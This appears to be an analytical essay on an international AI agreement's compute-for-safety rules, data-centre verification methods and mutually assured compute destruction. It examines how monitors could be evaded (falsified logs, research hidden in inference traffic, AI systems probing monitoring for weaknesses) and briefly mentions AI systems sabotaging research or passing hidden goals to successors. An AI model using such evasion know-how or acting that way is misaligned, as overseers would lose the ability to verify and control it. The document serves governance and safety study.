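After a method is published, governments still have to decide whether companies may train with it. In the Plan A scenario, a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 in continual learning, which would let an AI system learn new skills while it works. The method would be very valuable, but regulators judge a model's safety by testing it before release, and a model that kept learning could change afterwards. Chinese regulators consider the method acceptable, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain and threaten each other, and China eventually agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. More generally, the participating countries ban whatever most of them consider unsafe, with each country's view weighted by its bargaining power.

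A critic on LessWrong objects that Plan A describes in detail how each side could destroy the other's data centres, but has no procedure for settling the many disagreements that should never get that far. Treaties usually include such a procedure and limit what the parties can bargain over. The critic doubts that the omission is an oversight, since any procedure acceptable to the United States would probably be unacceptable to China, and vice versa.

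Someone at the AI Futures Project who helped write the plan replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better proposal, but that even without one, open research and mutual vulnerability would improve on the present situation. The critic answered that governments may refuse to join an agreement with so little structure.

The objection is strongest for methods that are both valuable and dangerous. If countries were slow to decide whether to ban such a method, they would all have it before any of them had agreed not to use it. Even if they banned it quickly, it would be one more forbidden method that a defector could use at once. An agreement could let companies describe such a method to a small group of reviewers and publish it only after a decision. Like filtered transparency, this would have the drawback that the public would have to trust the reviewers.

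### Giving the chips to someone else

Compute for safety could also go to organisations that do not sell AI. A nonprofit has no product that would benefit from an accidental capabilities discovery, and its staff have less reason to disguise capabilities work as safety research. But a donation of a quarter of a million chips would supply, in one hour, about 310 times the training compute that Anthropic's AI agents used in the August experiment on ten alignment failures. Few nonprofits could make good use of that much compute soon, unless they used many AI agents as researchers themselves.

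Many of the most useful experiments also require a frontier model's weights, which companies are reluctant to hand over and small organisations would find hard to protect. A company could keep the weights and let outside researchers run experiments in its data centres, although it would then have some control over what they studied. Restricting who uses the compute also does not stop findings from reaching capabilities work through publications or researchers who later join a company. Nonprofits can also change their aims, as OpenAI did after starting as one in 2015.

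A joint international laboratory could combine large amounts of compute with strong security. The parties to an agreement could put the chips reserved for safety work in a shared facility, staff it together and watch each other's work, so they would not need to inspect safety projects at dozens of companies. However, the laboratory would concentrate expertise, chips and frontier models in one place, and the host country could seize all of them if the agreement failed. Researchers would also take home what they had learned. The laboratory would probably work best for projects that need frontier weights or a great deal of compute, with smaller projects left to universities and nonprofits.

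### Limits on the models that do AI research

Another kind of rule restricts which models can be used rather than who can use them. The AI Futures Project's nine-month rule, for example, would keep the newest models out of AI research. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, a nine-month-old model can complete tasks about a fifth as long as the newest model can.

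Since the rule matters most when AI does most of the research, people who doubt that an intelligence explosion is coming could accept it without giving up much. It would also delay the point at which AI systems are capable enough to sabotage research or secretly pass their own goals on to their successors. The public would also get access to new models before companies use them internally for research, the reverse of the current order.

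Without an exemption, the same rule would also hinder safety research. But a company could abuse an exemption by having its newest model do capabilities research and calling it safety research. One solution is to allow AI systems to do safety research only on the compute whose results the company publishes.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, describes how a shorter wait could work. The company sends an auditor a hash, a short code that identifies one exact version of a model's weights. It may then use that version only for safety testing until the wait is over. The wait might be 10 days at first and rise to 90. Training can continue in the meantime, because a ban on further training would encourage companies to submit fewer versions for testing and would let better methods pile up unused. In an emergency, the auditor could release a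 version early, for example to stop a harmful model that was already causing damage.

elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, consider a cap on capabilities compute about as good as a wait or slightly better, and would ideally use both. A cap slows research immediately, while a wait has more effect later, as AI takes over more of the work. Adding a wait could therefore make up for the main weakness of fixed compute shares.

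### Company pledges and Anthropic's measures

Companies could adopt most of these measures voluntarily, but the best-known pledge of compute for safety was reportedly not kept. In July 2023, OpenAI promised to use 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to work on aligning AI systems far more capable than people. It dissolved the team responsible for this work in May 2024, after both team leaders resigned. One leader, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had struggled to get compute, and people familiar with its work told reporters that it never received the promised share.

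OpenAI's pledge had no public schedule and no auditor. It also referred to a fixed stock of chips. If the company's compute tripled every year, a fifth of its 2023 compute would be less than 1% of its compute three years later. A percentage of current compute, like the AI Futures Project's 25%, grows with the total.

ptd's *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (November 2026) called for companies to commit to reserving the same share of their compute, 25%, for safety once their models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The figure comes from nuclear power, where safety often accounts for 20% to 30% of capital costs. GPT-6 Astra scores 169, so the commitment would require nothing of companies for now, which might make it easier to obtain. But in the AI Futures Project's model, AI outperforms top human experts at a score of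 about 210, so the compute would arrive very late. ptd describes the demand as a modest precedent for stricter rules.

Anthropic went further in one respect that month when it postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference to alignment and related projects, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argues that companies must slow down enough to develop AI safely.

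Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for capabilities research. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company regards the wait as an experiment. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first.

Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) and Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026) each estimate the effects with the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. The last three columns show how much later each milestone would arrive if the wait applied throughout an intelligence explosion.

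| Wait | Length of task the permitted model can do, compared with the newest | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | AI able to do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 92% | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | 71% | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

The task lengths assume a doubling every four months. Lifland's figures in the second row are for a wait of 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock explain that the delays are short because researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. The delays to the later milestones are still longer than the wait, probably because slower research also postpones the models that follow. Lifland calls the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and useful practice, but wants longer waits.

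The six-week training delay has even less effect. Lifland estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, and suspects that this is slightly too low. The effect is small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues during the delay. If methods improve fourfold and the stock of chips triples each year, a run that starts six weeks late will have about a third more effective compute than if it had started on time. The late run then recovers much of the lost progress at once, which is why Lifland wants companies to slow their research on algorithms as well as their training runs.

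These estimates measure only the delay in capabilities. Six weeks may be enough to fix a particular security problem, and moving 100 people to alignment work could matter more than a forecast delay of a few days. Amodei argues that six weeks is a substantial sacrifice in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

However, outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic has given up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had finished one round of pretraining and would now use the chips for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an insider would probably expose such a pretence. When companies slowed down temporarily earlier in the year, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable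 pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Anthropic has begun to give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees, so they may be able to check where the chips went. Audited compute accounts would let rival companies and the public check too.

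## Checking by technical means what the chips are doing

A government that distrusts its rival will not accept a company's compute accounts as proof, and it may refuse to give the rival's auditors the access that trusted employees have. Most technical proposals therefore start with a narrower claim that instruments could confirm without exposing many secrets, namely that a data centre is running finished models and not training new ones. If inspectors could confirm that, most of the world's AI chips could keep serving customers during a pause.

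Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, split the problem into four tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that declared jobs ran as described, that the models, data and code have the properties the rules require, that the declared jobs account for everything a known data centre did, and that nobody is running a hidden one. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of checks:

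| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips record what they run | Rivals may not trust the chips' makers |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data that chips exchange, for comparison with the declared jobs | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Power meters and similar devices help estimate how much work the chips did | Several technical problems remain unsolved |
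| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Success depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies spy on the other side | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

According to Baker and colleagues, a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, and several together would cover one another's gaps. The last three need little preparation, but the technical layers need much more development before they could hold up against a determined state. All six are meant for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so they would miss many of the small experiments that produce new algorithms.

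Some chips already have a secure mode that can certify which model produced an answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) estimates that companies could offer this to customers within two or three years if a regulator required it. Such certification may be enough for a domestic law, but it is weaker for an agreement between the United States and China, because a government could pressure its own chip designers.

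Sensors avoid that problem because inspectors can supply them. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests one version on an H200 chip, comparing the electric current the chip draws with the work its operator has declared. But the way operators schedule work on their chips affects the readings, so sensors are better as supporting evidence. Most proposals for an agreement between rivals rely on the following methods instead.

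### Bandwidth limits

When thousands of chips train a model together, each group of chips calculates changes to the model's weights and sends them to the other groups. Chips that serve customers mostly receive and send text, which is far less data. The AI Futures Project would therefore remove the fast network between racks (cabinets that each hold dozens of chips) and limit the slower connection that remains.

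Suppose the limit is 10 megabytes a second per rack, and a model has a trillion parameters at one byte each. Sending one full update then takes

10^12 bytes ÷ 10^7 bytes per second = 10^5 seconds

or about 28 hours. At 4 terabytes a second, it would take a quarter of a second. A training run with 10,000 such updates would need more than 30 years for communication alone.

A limit of 10 megabytes a second hardly affects text. A token takes up about four bytes, so the limit allows 2.5 million tokens a second. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* (2026) estimates that a rack of 72 recent chips can generate only about 100,000 tokens a second. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes a similar arrangement, in which 128 chips have fast connections to one another and a very slow one to everything else.

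Images need more bandwidth than text, so Lucid would allow each rack 125 megabytes a second. It would also assign customers' requests to racks at random, which makes it hard for racks to pass work to one another. Lucid estimates that training a model with ten times as many parameters as today's largest would then take at least 350 times the usual chip-hours, and probably 1,000 to 10,000 times. Where Lucid was uncertain, it chose assumptions that favoured the cheat. But it produced the figures with an AI research tool, and nobody has yet built the system or tried to defeat it. Allowing ten times the bandwidth would also reduce the factor of 350 to 35.

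Training methods that need little communication weaken any such limit. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) of its recent papers includes one on how far these methods threaten the control of compute. By July 2026, the largest successful decentralised training run had reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

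A limit on traffic between racks also does little to restrict experiments that fit inside one rack. By Lucid's figures, a rack performs about 3 × 10^17 useful operations a second during training. At that rate, half of the innovations in Barnett's study would have taken one rack about an hour or less, and the most demanding about two weeks.

The equipment is ordinary network hardware, so the main burden would fall on developers. They would have to move web searches, code execution and other tools out of the racks, along with fine-tuning, interactive debugging and much experimental code.

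### Memory wipes

A rack that trains a model has to store its progress somewhere, so inspectors could prevent that progress from accumulating by requiring the operator to erase every rack regularly and reload only approved models.

The operator proves that it has erased a machine by filling the memory with numbers that the machine computes from a starting value chosen by the inspectors. The inspectors then ask for the contents of random locations and allow too little time to compute them again. If the answers are right, the memory had almost no room for other data. The operator has to erase all connected machines at once, because data could otherwise move from one to another.

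The engineering firm Amodo Design reports initial tests in *Memory Wipes*. It erased more than 1.9 of the 2 gigabytes of memory in a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, along with an attached disk. It then measured how fast a server with H200 chips could do the calculations a wipe requires. From these speeds it estimates that wiping one tray of newer GB200 chips would take 43 minutes without its disks and about 24 hours with them, because disks are slow to fill.

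A daily wipe would take up about 3% of a rack's working time if it lasted 43 minutes, and all of it if it lasted 24 hours. Data centres could keep the disks outside the racks, but Amodo has not yet worked out how to lay out such a building or how to wipe the memory in network switches.

Wipes and bandwidth limits reinforce each other. In the example above, a rack needs 28 hours to send one full update, so a daily wipe would destroy the update before the rack finished sending it.

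### Network taps and recomputation

A network tap copies traffic without interrupting it. A tap at the edge of a data centre captures every request that enters and every answer that leaves, if the building has no other connection. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a design in which inspectors receive only a hash of each message and the operator keeps the message itself.

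Later, the inspectors pick some of the hashes at random. The operator enters the matching requests into an isolated computer, which runs the declared model again and compares the new answers with the recorded ones. If the declared model cannot reproduce an answer, something else produced it. The operator does not know in advance which answers the inspectors will pick. If they recompute a fraction q of all answers and the operator has faked n of them, the chance of catching at least one is

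1 − (1 − q)^n

If each faked answer has a 0.1% chance (q) of being caught, inspectors have a 63% chance of catching an operator who fakes 1,000 answers and a 99% chance of catching one who fakes 5,000. A state that wants to cheat while staying in the agreement has to avoid detection every time.

Random checks already work in a setting with lower stakes, where no state was trying to defeat them. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) trained a model with help from computers that the organisers did not control, and could check those computers' outputs up to 100 times as fast as they were produced.

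AI chips also round numbers in ways that can differ between runs, so a cheat could blame a mismatch on rounding. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) finds that inspectors can reproduce the results of modern inference software exactly if they know a few key facts about how it ran. A check then either passes or fails. Thinking Machines, an AI company, reports that making its software reproducible slows it by about 5%.

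Cankaya estimates that taps at the edge of a data centre would add less than 0.01% to its cost, and that taps on the much heavier traffic inside would add 0.2% to 1.5%. For a $10 billion data centre, that is less than $1 million at the edge and $20 million to $150 million inside. Stock exchanges already use similar devices. The short copper cables within racks are harder to tap, and equipment to tap them would take at least a year to reach production.

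*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a tap for the edge of the cluster that would work without a processor that both sides trust. The tap would stop the results of hidden work from leaving the building but would not directly prevent the work. A secretly trained model could stay inside until its owner left the agreement, which is another reason for regular wipes.

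Recomputation also creates a secrecy problem, because the isolated computer handles model weights and customers' messages. The operator has to worry about theft if the inspectors supply the computer, but if the operator supplies it, the inspectors cannot be sure which program it runs.

### Limits on the size of each computation

Reuter and colleagues (2026) propose a way round this problem in *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*. A finished model produces each answer from fixed weights, a small input and a modest amount of calculation, whereas a training run has to build on everything it has learned so far. Inspectors could therefore limit the input and calculation behind each answer without seeing the program. Reuter and colleagues call work that fits within such limits compartmentalised, and argue that inference naturally fits while frontier training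 cannot.

Training takes far more input than a customer's request. A request of a million tokens takes up about 2 megabytes, while training on a trillion tokens, which is small by current standards, takes a million times as much. Dividing the run into short steps would not do much to keep it under the limit, because each step needs the current weights and other training records. For a large open model these take up 10 to 20 terabytes, five to ten million times as much as the request. Inspectors could therefore set the limit well above what customers need and still far below what training requires.

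Reuter and colleagues argue that even an algorithm designed to deceive inspectors could not pass the inspectors' checks while carrying out a frontier training run. If they are right, the operator could do the recomputation on its own machines and keep its secrets. Their case is only theoretical so far. One outside reader who studied Plan A's methods found the idea promising but had not yet established whether it works. The cost will depend on how much work the operator has to recompute.

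### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method of convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An operator could use one to prove, without revealing the model's weights, that an approved model produced a particular answer. Inspectors would not need to trust the operator's computers.

The obstacle to using such proofs is the compute they require. During the discussion of Plan A, someone tested them on tiny models and found that proving an output took over a million times as long as producing it. But inspectors need proofs only for random samples, and an operator that devoted 0.1% of its compute to proofs could still prove one token in a billion.

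At that rate, an operator could fake roughly a billion tokens before it should expect to be caught. The tester estimates that this could hide tens of terabytes of communication, enough for a few dozen full updates of the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example, far fewer than the 10,000 in the illustrative training run. A contributor to Plan A agreed that sampling might make the proofs practical, but had heard from specialists that long inputs could multiply the computation required by another 10,000. The tester doubts this, and the question is still open.

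Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, want to extend the method to training, so that a developer could prove how much compute a run used without revealing the model. They aim to keep the overhead below 10%. Earlier systems handled only inference or light fine-tuning, on models of up to about 13 billion parameters.

### What exists and what it would cost

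Companies have begun to test these methods in combination. Amodo Design is building a pilot that combines taps and recomputation on a rack of H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (2026). Lucid runs a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures. But Plan A's version of taps and recomputation requires 17 engineering tasks, and Amodo counted only four as active.

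*Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026) concludes that an agreement to stop training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Verification tools would allow the data centres to reopen. David is not an expert, but the state of the pilots supports this conclusion. A pause that began before the tools were ready would leave little compute for safety research at first, however much the parties wanted to reserve.

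Governments can influence how long that lasts. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, argues that investing in verification today affects which agreements will be politically possible later. Chinese and Western researchers have also started to work on verification together. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, draw on past cooperation between the two countries to examine what they could verify jointly.

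According to 80,000 Hours, the AI Futures Project expects the initial equipment to cost several billion dollars and to add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Lost working time could cost more than the equipment. If reproducible software slowed the chips by 5%, daily wipes took 3% of their time and recomputation used 1% of the compute, a data centre would lose about 9% of its output, which is still a small loss if the alternative is to switch it off.

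### Training is not the same as capabilities research

Even a test that detected training perfectly would not distinguish safety research from capabilities research, because both use training and inference.

| Activity | Mainly for | Under an inference-only rule |
|---|---|---|
| Compare sets of alignment training data | Safety | Blocked |
| Build a model with a known flaw to test detection methods | Safety | Blocked |
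| Train tools that reveal a model's internal features | Safety | Blocked |
| Monitor AI agents at work | Safety | Allowed |
| Have AI systems design better training methods | Capabilities | Allowed |
| Generate training data for use after the pause | Capabilities | Allowed |
| Train a larger model | Capabilities | Blocked |

A ban on training that still allowed inference would permit only part of the experiment in which Chen's AI agents fixed ten alignment failures. The agents could still propose fixes, which takes only inference, but they could not retrain any models to test them.

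Some safety research would be impractical even where it counts as inference, because it would take too long to move the data out of the racks. If each rack could send out 10 megabytes a second, a thousand racks would need about four months to send the 110 petabytes used to build Google DeepMind's second set of interpretability tools, and a single rack would need almost 350 years. Researchers could analyse the data inside the racks instead, but they would have to train their tools there.

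The AI systems in the fifth row of the table would pass every check described so far. Suppose a data centre uses a tenth of its chips to run an approved model that looks for better training methods. The traffic is ordinary text, each computation is small, recomputation confirms that the approved model wrote every word, and the operator has obeyed the rule.

Most of the resulting ideas would still need training experiments, so the rule would slow capabilities research. But some ideas would not need them, and untested ideas could accumulate until the pause ended. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that a durable halt has to restrict algorithms and data as well as compute. It lists 28 ways to check restrictions on research, many of which depend on people, such as whistleblowers and reviewers of training code.

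An inference-only rule is therefore a good way to stop the training of larger models, but it does little to favour safety research. If it covered every data centre, the compute reserve would lose much of its value for safety, while AI systems would continue to design algorithms.

### Approved lists and open training centres

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), Cankaya argues that inspectors learn too little from totals such as the share of compute used for training. The proposed system would identify each use of a model so that inspectors could check it against lists of approved models and banned uses.

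A list of approved models can keep out untested ones. It could also, for example, enforce the nine-month rule by approving the newest models for customers but not for AI research. Recomputation would show whether an unapproved model had produced an answer.

Cankaya considers the secret use of an approved model for a banned purpose the hardest violation to detect. Detecting it requires a person or software to read the text. In Cankaya's design, software on the isolated computer would examine random samples and report only what the parties had agreed to disclose, such as the number of suspected violations.

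False alarms could overwhelm the inspectors. Suppose one in 1,000 sampled conversations is banned capabilities research, and the software flags 90% of those and 1% of innocent conversations. In a million samples, it would flag 900 violations and 9,990 innocent conversations, so only about one alarm in 12 would be real. Technical faults would cause more false alarms. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to test the system for typical errors and agree in advance on how to investigate an alarm. They would also have to agree on what belongs on the lists, which Plan A leaves to bargaining.

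Plan A also puts the two kinds of work in separate data centres. Private centres serve customers and hold only finished models. All training happens in open centres, whose operators publish their research. Under the August proposal's shares, the hypothetical company with a million chips would have 700,000 in private centres and 300,000 in open ones. Inspectors could then count the chips in each kind of centre instead of sorting every job.

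This arrangement gives safety researchers a place to train models. It also makes it harder for a company to benefit secretly from an algorithm that AI systems have designed in a private centre. To test the algorithm at scale, the company would have to use either hidden chips or an open centre, where rivals could see it. The AI Futures Project estimates that about 99% of the compute relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare.

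The separation works best if AI systems that do safety research also run in the open centres. The parties could then ban all AI research in the private ones. The software that reads samples there would only have to distinguish AI research from other work. That is easier than distinguishing safety research from capabilities research, although much ordinary programming resembles both kinds of research.

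## Making the compute removable if the agreement fails

Private and open data centres keep customer work and research apart only while both governments let inspectors in. A government that expelled the inspectors could use all its chips for capabilities research. Plan A therefore includes a way to remove most of the chips if the agreement fails. Plan A calls this mutually assured compute destruction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutually assured destruction, under which each superpower could destroy the other even after a first strike.

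### Data centres within the rival's reach

Under the plan, once the agreement begins, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, where it could not defend them against China, and China would build its new ones in Canada. If the agreement collapsed, each side would move to seize the other's data centres, and the owner's staff would destroy the chips before leaving. Daniel Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that this should be much less dangerous than having the data centres in northern Virginia, near Washington, where China could remove them only by firing missiles. Another of the plan's authors wants the sites close to the rival, which would be more likely to have to fight a battle over distant ones or to decide that attacking them was not worthwhile.

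A second mechanism is built into the chips. New American chips would stop working unless they regularly received a coded message from China, and new Chinese chips would need one from the United States. Either government could then shut down its rival's data centres by withholding the codes. This would be fast and bloodless, but it could fail if somebody had tampered with the electronics. Kokotajlo recommends using both mechanisms, though either might be enough.

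Each country would also keep a stock of chips in what the plan calls cold storage, protected from its rival. The stock would be about as large as the country's total compute before the agreement, so a renewed race would start from roughly the old balance of compute. One author suggests also storing models that took a lot of extra compute to make safe, along with chips that can run only those models, so that some benefits of the safety research would survive if the agreement collapsed.

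The host countries may not cooperate. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations rather than sovereign states with their own interests. Kokotajlo replies that other countries could take their place, and that many would want to host the data centres. Mongolia has no AI industry, and in return for hosting it could get part ownership of the data centres or a right to see what they do. But a host could seize or destroy the chips in its territory, which would give it a say in whether the agreement survives.

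Electricity is another problem. A commenter in the AI Futures Project's launch discussion estimated that Mongolia's grid had a capacity of about 2 gigawatts, only twice what they thought one recent training run had needed. An author replied that the builders would build new power stations along with the data centres. That is possible, but the largest industrial investment in American history would then go to a country the United States could not defend.

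### What each side would have left

Davidson's essay for Forethought gives each country's share of the world's compute under the deal in 2040 and its share of the protected stock. The last two columns use the earlier estimate that the world will have 10,000 times as much compute in 2040 as in 2030.

| | Share under the deal, 2040 | Share of the protected stock | Compute in 2040 (world in 2030 = 1) | Compute after destruction |
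|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 35% | 80% | 3,500 | 0.8 |
| China | 20% | 8% | 2,000 | 0.08 |
| All others | 45% | 12% | 4,500 | 0.12 |

The United States has a little under twice as much compute as China while the deal holds, but would have ten times as much after mutual destruction. Carrying out its threat would turn a close race into one China would probably lose, so China has a strong reason not to do it. If American leaders understand this, they may expect to get away with a violation.

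The United States has an incentive to end the agreement, because destroying the compute would restore its old lead. A president worried about China catching up might welcome an excuse to do so. A critic who debated the plan with the AI Futures Project imagines that China could trigger the destruction to gain an advantage, if its economy depended less on AI chips than the American one. Which country would gain depends on whether compute or the rest of the economy mattered more afterwards.

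China would also keep some of its gains from the deal. It would have caught up in algorithms and probably in chip technology, and Davidson thinks its industrial strength would help it in a race to rebuild. If the deal failed and nobody destroyed anything, China would be in a much stronger position than it is today. Davidson worries this could lead to a single global dictatorship, but still thinks Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it raises the risk of Chinese dominance.

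The parties could choose different shares for the protected stock. A ratio of 35 to 20 would remove China's reason to hold back, but the United States would permanently give up its lead by signing, even if the deal later failed.

### Noticing a violation in time

To stop a secret race, the injured party must notice it, be able to destroy the chips in time, and decide to do so. Davidson doubts all three. If each step had an 80% chance of success once the previous one had succeeded, all three would succeed about 51% of the time. That would be enough in the middle case of the earlier break-even calculation, but the case with the lowest original risk required a success rate above 70%, or about 89% for each step.

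Detecting an intelligence explosion and destroying the chips may take too long. In one of the slower cases calculated earlier, an intelligence explosion in 2040 would last 19 days. If a rival took three days to notice it, four to decide what to do and two to destroy the chips, almost half of the explosion would already have happened. In the fastest cases, it would be over before the rival noticed it.

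Davidson expects a defector to disable the monitoring first, then start an intelligence explosion in secret and keep backing up the new weights and algorithms somewhere safe. It would also prepare to defend its own data centres and to destroy its rival's as soon as the rival found out. Even if the rival promptly destroyed the defector's data centres, the defector would then be ahead in the race to rebuild. It could also use millions of AI systems as capable as human experts to search for weaknesses in the monitoring. Davidson proposes that AI systems everywhere should refuse such work, but admits that strengthening the monitoring requires looking for the same weaknesses.

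Kokotajlo's answer is total research transparency. Under Plan A, a public website would show the activity of the research data centres in real time. Rival companies and governments would watch it and have a strong incentive to report anything suspicious. Monthly audits, by contrast, would give a company a month to cheat between visits, and a small group of officials may not recognise dangerous work that looks like alignment research.

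This would probably catch an open violation quickly. It does much less against a defector who falsifies the logs or hides research in the text that passes through a private data centre. One commenter on the plan thinks such quiet cheating is more likely than an open breach, because the cheat can keep it too small for anyone to destroy an economy over it.

The same commenter quotes the plan's standard of 99.99% confidence that inspectors have verified 99.9% of compute. In 2040, the remaining 0.1% would be ten times the world's total compute in 2030. The standard would have to become much stricter as the stock of chips grew, while AI systems were becoming better at defeating it.

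### Destroying the chips in time

The defector could disrupt its rival's military and fly in troops to hold its own data centres for a few days. It might also have secretly disabled the mechanism that makes its chips depend on the rival's codes. Davidson proposes banning American forces from the area around American data centres, including the countries near the host, and restricting other countries in the same way.

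Using both codes and vulnerable sites helps here, since a defector would have to defeat both. But the owner's demolition charges add little, because a country close to superintelligence would keep its chips running as long as it could and destroy them only when it was about to lose them anyway. The charges are better suited to an open breakdown, such as Kokotajlo's example of a war over Taiwan, in which both sides would have time to see what was coming and neither would want its chips to fall into enemy hands.

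### Choosing to destroy them

Davidson is most worried about whether the injured party would act at all. Suppose the United States breaks the deal in 2040 and China finds out:

| China's response | What happens to the chips | Compute, US to China | Speed of the race that follows | Immediate cost to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy the American data centres | The United States retaliates, and only the protected stocks remain | 10 to 1 | About the same as in 2030 | Enormous |
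| Join the race | Both countries keep everything | 1.75 to 1 | Possibly hundreds of times as fast | None at first |

The first response immediately deprives China of a large part of its economy and reduces its chance of winning. Its only advantage is a slower and therefore safer race. China will choose it only if its leaders believe at that moment that the fast race is terribly dangerous. They may have believed this when they signed, but leaders and public opinion change over the years.

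The condition can be written as

q × (risk in a fast race − risk after destruction) > L

where q is the probability that the violation is real and L is the economic loss from destruction, as a share of how bad a catastrophe would be. "Risk" covers everything that China's leaders would consider catastrophic, including American domination as well as an AI takeover.

Suppose they put the risk of catastrophe at 60% in a fast race and 40% if the chips are destroyed, and consider the economic loss from destroying them a tenth as bad as a catastrophe. If they are certain of the violation, destroying the chips lowers the risk by 20 percentage points and the economic loss is equivalent to adding 10, so they should act. If they think there is only a 40% chance that the violation is real, the expected reduction is 8 points and they should wait. If the economy depends so heavily on AI that the loss is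 a quarter as bad as a catastrophe, they should not act even when certain. These numbers are invented, but they show that the threat can become less credible as the economy comes to rely on the chips. However, a larger reserve also makes the fast race more dangerous, which strengthens the case for acting.

In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation prevents the act that both sides want to prevent. The United States does not launch its missiles at Russia because Russia would launch its own in return. In Plan A, by contrast, the aim is to prevent a race to superintelligence, and destroying data centres is the punishment for racing. Fear of retaliation discourages that punishment, which benefits the defector.

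The signal that a dangerous intelligence explosion has begun is also much less clear than the signal of a missile launch. The critic in the debate with the AI Futures Project points out that radar can detect a launch, and each side knows that the other has radar. To identify an intelligence explosion, governments would have to rely on experts who often disagree. The critic also fears that a government could use the lever for unrelated purposes, or that an unstable president could pull it, and so expects leaders to refuse to sign.

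Kokotajlo agrees that destroying the chips would be extremely costly, and says this is intentional. If it were cheap, countries would threaten each other's data centres over tariffs. The high cost would lead them to use ordinary diplomatic pressure in disputes over moderately worrying research, and to destroy the chips only to prevent something even worse.

Kokotajlo also accepts that a bluff could fail. In his example, a new American president favours AI, alignment research has made real progress, and American companies announce that they can now build superintelligence safely. Other governments have doubts but are not frightened enough to wreck their economies, so the United States goes ahead. In the terms used above, if they put the risk at 12% in a fast race and 8% after destroying the chips, destruction would lower it by only 4 percentage points. He still considers this outcome better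 than the present course, because the world would have had years to examine the companies' arguments. He adds that other countries would destroy the chips if they expected the United States to use superintelligence to conquer them.

This is a reasonable argument that Plan A is better than no agreement. It is a weaker argument for the large reserve, because the governments in the example could be wrong about the risk, and the extra chips would then make their mistake much harder to correct. Kokotajlo himself says his greatest concern is regulators approving something dangerous, and mutual destruction would not protect against that if nobody recognised the danger.

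### Factories and robots

Destroying data centres achieves little if the factories that make chips survive. At the growth rates used earlier, the world would add about 3,700 times its 2030 compute during 2039 alone, or about ten times the 2030 stock every day. Even a defector with a tenth of this production could replace the world's 2030 compute in a day, not counting the time needed to house and power the chips.

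The chip factories and robots also have to be removable. Plan A predicts that AI systems and robots will do most physical work by the late 2030s. If the robots survived, they could quickly build new chip factories to supply new data centres. The plan therefore confines factories and robots to special economic zones that the rival could easily destroy.

This makes the punishment complete but far more expensive. Davidson concludes that carrying it out would mean destroying most of the physical economy, which he thinks neither country is likely to do. He notes that the chip company Nvidia successfully lobbied the American government to remove export controls on its products. The owners of most of the economy would fight much harder against an order to destroy it. But sparing the factories and robots to limit the cost would gain the injured party only a short delay.

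### A third power

The arrangement becomes more complicated when another country or bloc can start a fast intelligence explosion. Davidson uses Europe as an example. Presumably the United States could reach some of Europe's data centres and China could reach others, so neither could destroy all of them alone. If Europe had 15% of the world's compute in 2040, with half within reach of each country, it would still have 750 times the world's 2030 compute after the United States destroyed the half it could reach.

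The United States would then have to trust China to destroy the other half. China might refuse, or might even have planned the explosion with Europe. Several other countries could pose the same problem by 2040.

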